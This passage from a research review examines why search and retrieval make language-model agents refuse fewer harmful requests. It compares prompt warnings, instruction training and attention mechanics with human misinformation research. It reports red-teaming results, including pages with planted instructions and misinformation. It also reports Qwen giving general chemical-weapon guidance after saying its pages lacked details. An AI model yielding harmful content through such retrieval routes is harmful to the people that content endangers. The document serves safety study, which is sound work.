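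RAG-Safety-Bench and the study by Nawal and colleagues largely agree on the three models they share, although RAG-Safety-Bench seems to count against the explanation because pages on the right subject made only one model clearly more harmful. That model, Qwen-2.5-7B, was also strongly affected by opposing pages in the study by Nawal and colleagues, where such pages had no reliable effect on Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-8B. The agreement is weaker for level 2 pages, which are closer to Indira Saravanan and Fraser's pages on the same subject, because level 2 pages raised the scores of Gemma and Llama by about 0.4 points. The five-point scale may pick up half-answers that a judgment of "safe" or "unsafe" misses.

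The instructions differed as well. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told models with pages to answer only from those pages, which should hold back anything the models learned in training. How much this matters is uncertain. An and colleagues compared that instruction with one that also allowed the model's own knowledge and got nearly the same rates of unsafe answers. Qwen didn't always follow the instruction. Asked about a chemical weapon, it wrote that the pages lacked the details, then gave general guidance anyway. With random pages, it wrote only that the details were missing.

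Connor Desai and Reimers suspect that a retraction can itself make people think of the paint and gas. An opposing page may affect a model in a similar way, by making a subject more prominent in the context. That would resemble being reminded of something more than continuing to believe a retracted claim.

### The task invites an answer

The third explanation is that the page matters less than the model's task. A request to fetch a document and write something from it resembles the ordinary summarising that developers train models to do. Yu and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind, and An and colleagues suspect that combining information from documents is too unlike the situations in which models learn to refuse.

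Nawal and colleagues compared three ways of delivering the same pages.

| Delivery route | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| The model fetches the page in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |
| The user's message contains the text of the page | 2.47 |
| The model fetches the page in an earlier turn, before the harmful request | 2.44 |

They attribute the gap between fetching a page for the request and fetching one earlier to a "commitment bias", meaning that a model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it by fetching a page. This could happen without anything like a human sense of commitment, because the model's tool call is part of the context from which it computes its next word, and a refusal may be a less likely continuation of a text in which the task has already begun.

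Further tests on six of the models ruled out some alternative explanations. A longer conversation doesn't fully explain why fetching the page in an earlier turn helps, since an exchange of greetings before the usual request gave only a third of the benefit. The page's effect also doesn't seem to fade gradually as the conversation goes on. One unrelated question between the page and the request lowered the score by another 0.11 points, and a second lowered it by only 0.02. Among six commercial models, five were more harmful when they fetched the page for the request, while DeepSeek-V3 was less harmful.

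Text order could also explain these results. When a model fetches a page for a harmful request, the page comes between the request and the answer. In the other two routes, the request comes after the page. Those two routes have almost identical scores, although only one uses a tool. Perhaps models refuse more often when the harmful request is the last text before the answer. Pasting the page below the request, with no tool call, would separate the effect of order from the effect of commitment, but Nawal and colleagues did not try this.

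The tool instructions could also explain some of the gap between fetched and pasted pages. In both routes that use the tool, the system prompt told the model to call the tool first and then use the result to answer the request. This pushed the model towards answering in a way that the prompt for pasted text did not. The instructions can't explain the gap between the two fetching routes, because both routes used them.

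Most of the effect doesn't depend on whether the model fetches the page itself. Retrieval raised the average score by 0.86 points when the model fetched the page for the request, and pasted text raised it by 0.67. But the pasted version also asked the model to base its answer on the text, so the tasks also differed.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* shows that refusal rates can fall even when no web page is retrieved. In that paper, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests in several forms. The requests came from AgentHarm, a test set that pairs each harmful task with tools the model can use to carry it out. The figures below are refusal rates averaged over the eight models.

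| How the researchers presented the request | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 0.92 |
| Agent wording in the system prompt, no tools | 0.94 |
| Tools visible, softened agent wording, reply in words | 0.77 |
| Tools visible, full agent wording, reply in words | 0.69 |
| Tools visible, full agent wording, order to call a tool | 0.53 |

Describing the model as an agent in the prompt made almost no difference to refusals on its own. Showing the models the tools lowered refusals in all eight, even when the researchers asked for a reply in words, and ordering the models to use a tool lowered refusals further.

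This is the best evidence that the task itself matters, but it is about carrying out actions, not reading pages. The visible tools also included the ones needed for the harmful task, so the list of tools was itself relevant text. Rodríguez and colleagues used an automated judge for the two versions without tools and looked for tool calls in the others, so the results in the table don't all use the same measure.

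The way the retrieved text is written may also matter. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines agents that store lessons from past tasks and retrieve them for new ones. Some agents that had acted safely stopped doing so once they retrieved these lessons, even when the lessons were harmless. The paper attributes this to the lessons being written as actions to carry out. A web page of instructions might have a similar effect, while a descriptive encyclopedia article might not.

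### Was the loss independent of content?

The claim by Yu and colleagues holds up reasonably well for the amount of text. When Nawal and colleagues replaced each page with a 400-word summary, the average rise in six models fell only from 0.92 to 0.58 points. An and colleagues found that more passages made models less safe, but a single passage already had a marked effect.

The subject of the retrieved page does matter. In both studies that tested unrelated pages, harmfulness stayed near or below its level without retrieval. The search agents that Yu and colleagues used would seldom have retrieved such pages.

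The comparison with unrelated pages can't show that the content of the page is responsible and the task is not. The models with unrelated pages had the same instructions to answer, but a model can't write an answer from a page that has nothing to do with the request. An unrelated page removes the answer and the reminder of the subject, and makes the task impossible. Harm should fall whichever of these three changes is responsible.

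No experiment has separated the effects of the subject, the answer and the task. Nawal and colleagues, An and colleagues, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser all told their models to use the relevant text they supplied. None of them put a relevant page in the context and then made the harmful request without referring to the page. If the model still refused less in that test, the subject or the answer would have to be responsible, whereas if its refusals returned, the task would be.

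Until someone runs that test, the evidence suggests that a page's facts, its subject and the task all matter. A page that contains specific facts the model lacks makes harmful answers much more common. The page's subject alone has a clear effect in some models, especially the Qwen models, and little effect in others. The task matters when tools are involved, and perhaps in every case, but nobody has measured how much.

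The mixture matters for the comparison with people. "Continued influence of content" fairly describes a model that keeps using facts from a page after being told to disregard it. It only loosely describes a model that draws on its training after a page has raised the subject. If the task itself causes the effect, the description is wrong, because nothing the page says is influencing the answer.

The effect of a warning should also depend on which of the three explanations is right. If the harmful details come from the page, an instruction to disregard the page should help. If they come from training, a model could follow that instruction completely and still give them. If the model answers because the task invites an answer, a warning about the page doesn't address the cause. In that case, it would be more likely to help to tell the model to judge the request as if no page had been retrieved,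 or to fetch the page before the request arrives.

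## Do warnings in the prompt restore refusals?

Safety instructions in the prompt recovered a little under half of the refusals that five small models lost when they could search. This estimate comes from experiments by Yu and colleagues, who ran each of their three search agents with and without two such instructions. It is harder to tell whether the instructions made the models discount what they had read, as a warning does with people, or simply made them refuse more often.

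### Two ethical checks

The model is instructed to check for safety problems before it searches and again before it answers. If it finds a problem before searching, it can either make its query more neutral or explain why it can't proceed. Before answering, it should revise its reply where needed and note any uncertainty.

Neither instruction tells the model to disregard what it has read, or warns that a page on a dangerous subject can make it less likely to refuse. Both are also fairly lenient. An agent could arguably follow them without refusing anything, by turning a harmful request into a neutral query, reading an encyclopedia article and adding a note of caution to its answer.

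Yu and colleagues always used the two instructions together, so their results can't show which one helped.

### How much of the loss remains

The paper doesn't report a residual share, but its published refusal rates are enough to calculate one. Across the 60 combinations of model, test set and agent, weighted equally, the average refusal rate is 0.866 without retrieval, 0.648 with retrieval, and 0.748 with retrieval and the safety instructions.

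residual share = (0.866 − 0.748) / (0.866 − 0.648) = 0.54

About 54 per cent of the loss therefore remained. The sampling error is roughly 5 percentage points in either direction, if the errors in the 60 combinations are independent. The choice of scale matters more, because the share rises to 62 per cent on the log-odds scale.

The table gives the averages for each test set. Its last column applies the same formula to the judge model's content grades, which measured how well replies avoided stereotypes (BBQ and AIR-Bench) or harm (XSTest and SafeArena).

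| Test set | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval with instructions | Residual share, refusals | Residual share, content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| SafeArena | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On three of the four test sets, the instructions restored refusals better than they restored content quality. They may have mainly stopped answers that were already fairly mild, in which case the refusal rate overstates how protective they were.

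The residual share varied considerably by model, from 0.40 for LLaMA and 0.42 for Gemma to 0.61 for Mistral, 0.71 for Qwen and 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o-mini figure is the least certain, because that model lost only 0.11 of its refusal rate on average. The share also varied with the agent software. With the same instructions, it was 0.44 in the AutoGen web agent and 0.61 in the Agno one.

The overall figure of 0.54 falls within the range of 0.42 to 0.70 for single warnings and instructions in people. But the figures for the five models vary over a slightly wider range, so the match is weak evidence of a similar process in models and people.

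### From full recovery to none

Individual combinations vary even more than the averages. These three are among the most extreme, with the 95 per cent intervals from the paper.

| Combination | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval with instructions | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, AutoGen web agent, SafeArena | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.61 ± 0.08 | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0 |
| Qwen, Agno web agent, AIR-Bench | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.43 ± 0.08 | 1 |
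| GPT-4o-mini, Wikipedia agent, XSTest | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.06 | 0.76 ± 0.07 | 1.82 |

LLaMA's refusal rate rose by 0.21, far more than chance would explain. It is less certain that LLaMA recovered completely, because the difference between its first and last rates is zero with an interval of about 0.08 either way, so up to 40 per cent of the loss could remain. For Qwen, the intervals are wide enough that the instructions could have recovered up to 30 per cent of the loss. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate was 0.09 lower with the instructions than without them, but the interval for that drop just includes zero.

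With the instructions, the refusal rate rose in 50 of the 60 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in nine. The rise exceeded its own interval in 27 combinations, but none of the falls did. The instructions therefore helped on average and did no clear harm in any combination.

Yu and colleagues mention only one full recovery in their text, the Qwen model with Wikipedia on BBQ, where the rate fell from 0.90 to 0.79 and returned to 0.90. Their published rates include a second, the LLaMA result above, and three more combinations end within 0.01 of the baseline. Their introduction states that prompt-level mitigation strategies "fail". This is true in that the instructions seldom recovered the whole loss, but it understates the effect of a measure that recovered 46 per cent of the loss and requires only a few lines of text from an operator.

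The instructions were not tested with the larger Gemma models, or with the system that chose Wikipedia passages by similarity of meaning. The results therefore don't show whether a stronger model makes better use of a warning.

### Discounting the page or refusing more of everything

Yu and colleagues never tested the models with the safety instructions but no search tool, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the instructions made the models discount the page or made them more cautious in general.

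The gap matters because general caution could account for the whole gain. With retrieval, the instructions raised the odds of a refusal from 1.84 to 2.97, a factor of about 1.6. If they had raised the odds by the same factor without retrieval, the refusal rate there would have gone from 0.87 to 0.91. Retrieval would still have cut the odds of a refusal to less than a third of that new baseline, the same proportional drop as without the instructions. The instructions would then have made the model more likely to refuse with or without retrieval, but would not have reversed any of retrieval's effect.

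A rise from 0.87 to 0.91 is easy to miss, and the XSTest baseline of 0.97 leaves almost no room for a rise. Refusals of harmless requests would show general caution more clearly, but Yu and colleagues did not test the safety instructions on such requests.

The instructions may also have changed which pages the agents read. An agent that considers safety before it searches may decline without searching. Or it may send a more neutral query, get pages that don't answer the request, and reply that it found nothing useful, which the judge might count as a refusal. In the minibus experiment, every warned student read the same story, so the warning could only affect how they used it.

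A cleaner test would give the model the same page with and without the warning. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept the pages fixed but used no safety instructions. They suggest that their test set could be used in future to measure the effect of such instructions.

### What system prompts usually change

Evidence from models without a search tool makes general caution a plausible explanation. A refusal rate reflects both how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses either. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) separated the two using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for similar problems in perception and memory.

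H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.90 becomes 1.28.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

In an invented example, a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and 10 per cent of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. With a stern system prompt, it refuses 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 18 per cent of the harmless ones. Its d′ is still 2.56, so it is no better at telling the two apart. Only c has changed, to −0.36, because the model now refuses more requests of both kinds.

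Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote eight kinds of system prompt, with priorities such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. They tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. After allowing for the other factors, the kind of prompt accounted for 29 per cent of the remaining variation in c but only 8 per cent of that in d′. All 13 models refused more readily with prompts that prioritised refusing than with prompts that prioritised answering, although the commercial models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

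The average c was 0.553 with prompts about answering and 0.302 with prompts about refusing. For a model with a d′ of 2.35, which is typical of the averages in the study, that change would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 73 to 81 per cent, and refusals of harmless ones from 4 to 7 per cent. This eight-point gain on harmful requests is close to the ten points that the safety instructions added in the search agents. The two studies made different comparisons, since Yu and colleagues did not start from a prompt that encouraged answering. Still, a model could show a gain of that size without discounting anything it has read.

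Ecker and colleagues ruled out general caution as the explanation for their warned students, but no such evidence exists for the search agents.

### Telling a model to distrust or disregard the text

No published study seems to have told a model to disregard a retrieved page and then counted its refusals of harmful requests. An and colleagues came close. They told models to use only their own knowledge when no passages were provided, and to use either the passages alone or both sources when passages were provided. They did not provide passages and tell the models to use only their own knowledge, which would have tested this directly.

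In the closest experiment on distrust, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked search agents harmless questions and added one unreliable web page to the real search results. Their paper, *SafeSearch: Automated Red-Teaming of LLM-Based Search Agents*, is a separate project from Zhan and colleagues' paper of the same name. They wrote 300 such cases, covering misinformation, biased material, hidden advertising, harmful advice and planted instructions. An agent failed if its answer had the bad consequence the page was meant to produce, such as recommending a dubious product.

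A reminder in the prompt that some websites may be unreliable reduced failures only a little, and Dong and colleagues call this reminder largely ineffective. Failures fell by about half when another model removed suspicious pages before the agent read them, although this filter caught only 44 per cent of the unreliable pages.

GPT-4.1-mini, the model used as the filter, could often identify an unreliable page when that was its only task. But when it had to answer a question, it often relied on such pages, even with the reminder. This resembles the behavior of the students who recalled the retraction but still blamed the paint and gas. It also fits the forecast based on the minibus experiment, in which a warning had little effect until readers knew which claim it applied to.

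The filter deleted pages, whereas a retraction leaves the false claim in the reader's memory, so the filter's success doesn't show that a model can discount a page it has been warned about. The questions were also harmless and called for better answers, not refusals. A reminder that pages may be unreliable would be even less relevant to an accurate article on a poison.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested an instruction closer to an order to disregard. Models rated how aversive they found a task, and the ratings fell when they had a tool whose description used words such as "strain" and "baseline". The researchers then added an instruction to the system prompt to treat that language as cosmetic and to report only on how the task had gone. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell about as much as before. Claude Opus 4.5, which had used the tool 32 times without the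 instruction, did not use it at all with the instruction.

Ratings of this kind are very different from refusals, and a tool description is not a web page. But the Claude result suggests that an instruction could also work by leading an agent to avoid the text it should ignore. Participants in the human experiments did not have that option. In a search agent, avoidance would raise the refusal rate without making the model better at disregarding a page it has already read.

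### Specific warnings and late reminders

In people, a specific warning worked better than a general one. Nobody appears to have compared the two on refusals after retrieval, but Gupta and Tanwisuth made a similar comparison without retrieval. They wrote each kind of prompt in three versions. The vague version only named a priority, such as safety. The explicit version also stated when to apply that priority, and the fullest version added what to do when in doubt. Clearer prompts made the models refuse more readily but did not reliably help them tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

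If the same holds after a search, a specific warning will restore more refusals than a vague one, as the human research predicts, though perhaps for a different reason. The minibus warning explained an error in reasoning, whereas the explicit prompts gave the models rules about when to refuse. An experiment that counted only refusals of harmful requests would seem to confirm the human finding even if the models had just become stricter.

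One of the eight kinds of prompt told models to treat retrieved, quoted and tool text as untrusted, to stop them from following instructions inside it. A model could obey this prompt fully and still use the facts on the page.

A warning in the system prompt comes before the page, but an operator's software could also add one after the page, directly before the answer. No published work seems to compare how these two positions affect refusals. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) varied the position of the user's request, rather than of a warning. They collected 1,543 risky requests, each with web documents averaging about 5,400 words, and placed the request before the documents in one run and after them in another. Their main score counts a case as safe only if both replies are safe, so it can't show which order works better.

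These requests would suit an experiment on warnings, because the documents had a large effect even on commercial models. GPT-4o replied safely to 73.7 per cent of the requests alone and to 40.4 per cent with the documents. The rate fell partly because a request with documents counted as safe only if both replies were safe. Even if the documents had made no difference, the rate would have fallen to about 54 per cent, assuming the two replies were independent. The rest of the drop is large enough to give a fairly stable residual share, meaning the fraction of the documents' effect that remains after a warning.

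### Training models to rank their instructions

A warning can work only if the model gives it enough weight. Stating in the prompt that system instructions rank above retrieved text adds little. *IHEval* (2025), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, tried a prompt that ranked the system message first and tool outputs last, and found no noticeable improvement. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 14.0 in one condition and 17.1 in the other.

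Further training helps more, though not equally for every model. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) reports that models trained on instruction priority performed better when lower-priority text contradicted their task. On one group of tasks, a Qwen model trained with the best method scored 70.7, but a Llama model scored only 15.2.

These results concern conflicts between instructions, which an ordinary web page seldom creates. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks five sources: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, the user's settings, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. The model must follow the higher-ranked source when instructions from two sources conflict, and should follow both when they are compatible. This rule therefore doesn't cover an article that only gives information.

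Dong and colleagues found the same difference between instructions and information. A GPT-5 agent with a search tool never followed the instructions they planted in pages, but it remained vulnerable to other kinds of unreliable page. Across the agents they tested, misinformation was the most serious problem, and planted instructions were less serious.

Training on instruction priority could still help indirectly, by making models follow the warning more reliably. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trained a model on user prompts, half of which another model had rewritten to conflict with the system prompt. The trained model earned rewards for working out how the two prompts related, following the system prompt where they conflicted, and still helping with the rest. A harmful request conflicts with a safety rule in the system prompt in the same way,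 whether or not a web page comes between them, so a model with this training should be more likely to obey the rule after a search. This is a prediction, because the training used no retrieved text.

Training on harmful requests with a search tool has had a much larger effect than any of the prompts. The search agent that Zhan and colleagues trained for safety rarely searched on the StrongREJECT requests, so those results are weak evidence of how it behaves with a page in its context. In another test, with 919 harmful requests, the agent searched on 21.8 per cent and gave harmful answers to 2.2 per cent. Even if every harmful answer followed a search, it gave no harmful answer to about nine in ten of the requests it searched on. A version trained only to answer factual questions gave harmful answers to 32.4 per cent of the same requests.

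The safer agent had also learned to write safer queries, so it may have read less dangerous pages. But it had not simply become stricter. Zhan and colleagues trained another version without rewards for helpful replies or safe queries on harmful requests. That version's rate of harmful answers was almost as low, at 3.0 per cent, but its safe replies scored 1.84 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 2.69 for the full method.

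## What happens inside a model to text it has been told to disregard?

Language models usually use causal attention, which lets each token draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. A warning that comes after a piece of text therefore cannot change what the model has stored about that text, only how the model uses it.

### How a model stores what it reads

For each token, the model computes an internal state, a long list of numbers that it updates in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from the states of earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. By the last layer, the state at the word "paint" may represent where the paint was as well as the word itself. The software stores the information from these states that it will use to process later tokens. Recomputing the states would give the same numbers, because nothing after a token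 affects its state.

Take three short sentences about the warehouse fire: "The closet held paint. That report was wrong. What fed the flames?"

1. The state at "paint" draws on "The closet held", so it can represent the claim that the closet contained paint. It contains no sign that the claim is false.
2. The state at "wrong" can draw on the state at "paint", so it can represent that someone has withdrawn the claim. The state at "paint" stays exactly as it was.
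3. At the question mark the model starts its answer. It can read the claim, the correction or both, and the answer depends on the weight it gives to each.

The warning can also come first, as in "The next report is wrong. The closet held paint. What fed the flames?" The model's internal state at "paint" can then represent a claim already marked as false, and the model can still draw on the warning directly when it processes the question. Whether it does either depends on its training.

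Ecker and colleagues warned their students before the minibus story for a similar reason, but for a model, the difference between early and late warnings follows from the model's design.

Causal attention also limits what a retrieved page can change. The page usually comes after the user's request, so it can't change the states the model computed while reading the request. If those states represent the request as harmful, they still do after the page arrives, so the loss of refusals must come from what the model computes afterwards. But turning on a search tool also changes the system prompt, which comes before the request and can affect how the model encodes it.

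### Does the order matter in practice?

The order of the prompt makes a large difference in reading tests. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.3 per cent correct when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5 per cent when it came last. The lower score was hardly better than their score with no passage, although they could still repeat the options accurately.

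Models that read in both directions showed almost no gap, which points to causal attention as the cause. When the passage comes last, the model encodes the options before seeing the passage and has to compare the two in the single step before it answers. Repeating the options below the passage recovered 8.2 points. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the gap from 14.7 points to 7.5, since the reasoning gave them new tokens that could draw on both the options and the passage.

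A note placed below a retrieved page is in the same position as the passage that came last. The note is probably easier for a model to use, because "disregard this page" is much simpler than a passage full of evidence. The result for step-by-step reasoning suggests that a note placed there will work better in models that reason before they answer.

Placing a warning first also has a drawback, since its influence may fade. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the trace of an early prompt in later states fades as the model generates text. If every token attended equally to all the earlier ones, a 50-token warning would receive 5 per cent of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 0.5 per cent after 10,000. Real models distribute attention very unevenly, and they can still attend to the warning's own states when answering. Even so, a warning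 at the top of a long context may well need more weight than one just above the answer.

### Sentences that change their meaning

A sentence can also lead its reader to a wrong interpretation and then correct it. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer seems to be what the man hunted until "ran" shows that it isn't. People who have just read such a sentence are slightly more likely to give the next verb an object, as if the abandoned interpretation were still active.

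Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, found the same tendency in language models. Averaged over 22 models, the effect was about three quarters as strong as after a sentence in which the deer was the object. Ding then replaced the models' internal states at "the deer" with states from a version with a comma after "hunted", where the deer is never the object. On average, 37 per cent of the effect remained in nine models, and almost none in the two largest. Replacing the states at later words, where the model had already seen the correction, left the effect intact. The model was therefore still using the old interpretation stored at "the deer" when it processed later text.

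### Statements that someone corrects

Ding also tested plain factual corrections, which are closer to the fire story. A typical item gives the day of a meeting as Thursday, then corrects it to Monday. Ding measured how likely the model was to continue "To confirm, the meeting is on" with each day. The test used 200 such items, built from ten templates, and nine models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

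A word's mere presence in the context makes a model more likely to repeat it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found this even for random words, and *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found it for whole sentences, including false ones, in 26 models. Ding therefore used a control in which the dinner, not the meeting, is on Thursday. The model reads "Thursday" just as often but is never told that the meeting is on that day.

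pull = log(odds of Thursday over Monday after the correction) − log(odds of Thursday over Monday in the control)

In eight of the nine models, the corrected statement multiplied the odds of the wrong day by about 1.8 to 10, a pull of 0.6 to 2.3 nats (natural-log units). The ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved away from the corrected value by 2.2 nats.

A model can show a pull of this size and still prefer the correct day. Suppose a model in the control gives Thursday a probability of 1 per cent and Monday 99 per cent. A pull of 1.8 nats multiplies the odds of Thursday by about 6, which raises its probability to just under 6 per cent. The model would still answer "Monday" almost every time. Ding states in the discussion that eight models "still prefer" the corrected value, but the pull alone doesn't show this. It also doesn't give a residual share, which would require a comparison with an uncorrected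 statement.

Seven of the nine models were base models, which developers have not trained to follow instructions. Of the two instruction-trained models, one had a pull of 1.8 nats and the other was the exception. The experiment therefore can't show how strong the effect is in typical chatbots, and it did not measure refusals.

### Two routes to the answer

The old value can reach the answer by two routes. When producing the answer, the model may attend directly to the original statement, or it may attend to words in between, including the correction, whose internal representations already carry the value. Ding tested this by blocking attention between chosen parts of the text. The last two columns of the table give the fraction of the pull that remained.

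| Model | Pull (nats) | Odds multiplied by | Answer can't read the statement | Later text can't read the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.65 | 5.2 | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.79 | 6.0 | 1.64 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.17 | 8.8 | 1.34 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.26 | 9.6 | 2.08 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.57 | 4.8 | 1.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.88 | 6.6 | 0.48 | −0.20 |
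| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.35 | 3.9 | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.56 | 1.8 | −3.02 | 2.90 |

In the top five models, the pull towards the old value persisted even when the answer could not attend to the original statement, so the value must have reached the answer through later words. Ding counts a sixth model in this group, but it can only be Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no such pull.

In Llama-3.1-70B, the statement seems to influence the answer by both routes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the statement lost most of its influence when the answer had no direct access to it, which suggests that the direct route matters most. It kept all its influence in the other test, which makes sense only if the answer still had direct access to it there. The fractions for Qwen2.5-32B are hard to interpret because the statement had so little influence to begin with.

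Deleting a page from a model's stored states can fail to remove all its information, because the states of later text may retain some of it. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes a test in which a model is given a document saying that the capital of France is Tokyo and answers "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document from the stored states and asked the model where its answer had come from. It still named the document as its source, apparently because the states of the question and the answer had kept that information. Software that removes a page and recomputes everything after it would avoid this problem, except where the model's own words repeat the page.

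Irrelevant text can also affect an answer indirectly. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated sentences before simple prompts, such as a remark about computers before "The capital of Germany is". This lowered the models' support for the right answer. Blocking the middle layers' attention from the last position to the unrelated text recovered little of the loss. Replacing those layers' contributions with what they would have been without the text recovered 41 to 90 per cent, but the same method also removed much of the benefit of helpful text.

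### Does an early label change what the model stores?

A warning placed before a text can change how a model encodes it, but one small test suggests that this may not matter much. Ding put the label "Mistake:" before the false statement, saved the resulting internal states, and swapped them into the ordinary version, where the correction comes later. The statement kept 72 to 108 per cent of its influence across the eight models.

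The label could still help in another way, because the model can attend to it when processing later words. Ding's figures seem to show that the early label left the old value less likely than the late correction did, by 0.1 to 2.0 nats, in six of the eight models. If so, warning first may be better, mainly because the warning remains available when the model answers. But a single word is a weak warning, and a paragraph explaining what to distrust might change the encoding more.

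### Instructions to correct false information

An instruction to correct errors makes models notice more of them but improves their final answers much less. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, gave eight models 400 maths questions to which they had added plausible but wrong equations. Without special instructions, the models properly corrected the equations in 9.75 per cent of cases and followed them in 41.75 per cent. When a system prompt told them to correct misinformation, they corrected the equations in 48.25 per cent of cases and still followed them in 31.00 per cent.

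A model can't follow an equation that isn't there, so the baseline for following is zero and the residual share is 31.00 / 41.75, or 0.74. The accuracy results are worse. The table covers only questions each model answered correctly in an earlier run without the wrong equations.

| Model | Accuracy without wrong equations (%) | With them (%) | With them and the instruction (%) | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
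| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.7 | 40.7 | 26.8 | 1.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.3 | 38.4 | 38.7 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.4 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.4 | 56.7 | 69.1 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 95.2 | 73.5 | 74.9 | 0.93 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.9 | 26.4 | 21.4 | 1.10 |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 88.2 | 55.8 | 55.0 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0 | 85.6 | 88.2 | 0.79 |

The shares average 0.98, so the instruction recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. Many of the corrections were wrong. When given the instruction, the smallest Llama model attempted a correction in about half the cases, but nearly all these attempts introduced new errors or left old ones in place.

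For GPT-4o-mini, the instruction also lowered accuracy on questions without any wrong equations, from 98.0 to 96.1 per cent. If the warned model's loss is measured from 96.1, the remaining loss is 7.9 points instead of 9.8, and the residual share falls from 0.79 to 0.64. The residual shares for Yu and colleagues' search agents have the same ambiguity.

When Feng and colleagues inserted a correct equation at different points in the reasoning of three small Llama models, the correction helped most in the first tenth of the steps. We would expect this from causal attention, since every later step can draw on an early correction, while a late one leaves the faulty steps in the context. Training GPT-4o-mini to make its corrections in the first step raised its accuracy when given wrong equations from 85.6 to 95.1 per cent.

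### Which source should the model trust?

Telling a model to check a page can make it more likely to adopt the page's false claims if the instruction also makes the page the main source. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models news questions with a passage that supported a false answer. One prompt allowed them to use both the passage and their own knowledge. Another told them to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or give no answer. For events before the end of the models' training data, all five models tested adopted the false answer more often with the checking prompt. The rate rose from 34 to 87 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 43 to 75 per cent for GPT-5.1.

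A warning that the passage might mislead, combined with an instruction to prioritise the model's own knowledge, restored 82.5 to 98.9 per cent of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced. It barely reduced accuracy when the passage was true. The comparison is with the checking prompt rather than with no passage, so these figures don't give a residual share. Still, the result shows that models can disregard a false passage when they can answer correctly without it and the prompt clearly specifies which source to prefer.

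Without such knowledge, a model that distrusts the passage has little else to base an answer on. On more recent events, the checking prompt led Claude 3.7 Sonnet to stop adopting the false answer in 247 cases, but it gave no answer in 243 of them and the right answer in only four. *MisleadQA* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. An instruction to answer only from applicable context cut the rate of choosing a misleading answer from 29 to 15 per cent, but the share of questions left unanswered rose from 12 to 78 per cent.

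Operators often want the model not to answer a harmful request, so an instruction of this kind could raise the refusal rate. But the model would be refusing because it lacks a source, and these refusals may not last if it can already produce the harmful details from its training.

### Disregarding what came before

A later instruction to disregard earlier text doesn't always cancel that text's influence. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed small models to abandon correct answers to factual questions. They then repeated each question with an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge and disregard any prior claims. These are the results for 46 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had accepted a false answer.

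| What remained of the conversation | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 16 |
| The question and the model's first, correct answer | 32 |
| The question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

If the instruction had made the model ignore the conversation entirely, the results should have been about the same in every row. But all four versions contained the instruction, so comparing them doesn't show how much it helped. Dutta and colleagues tested Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same way, and the differences in those models were not reliable.

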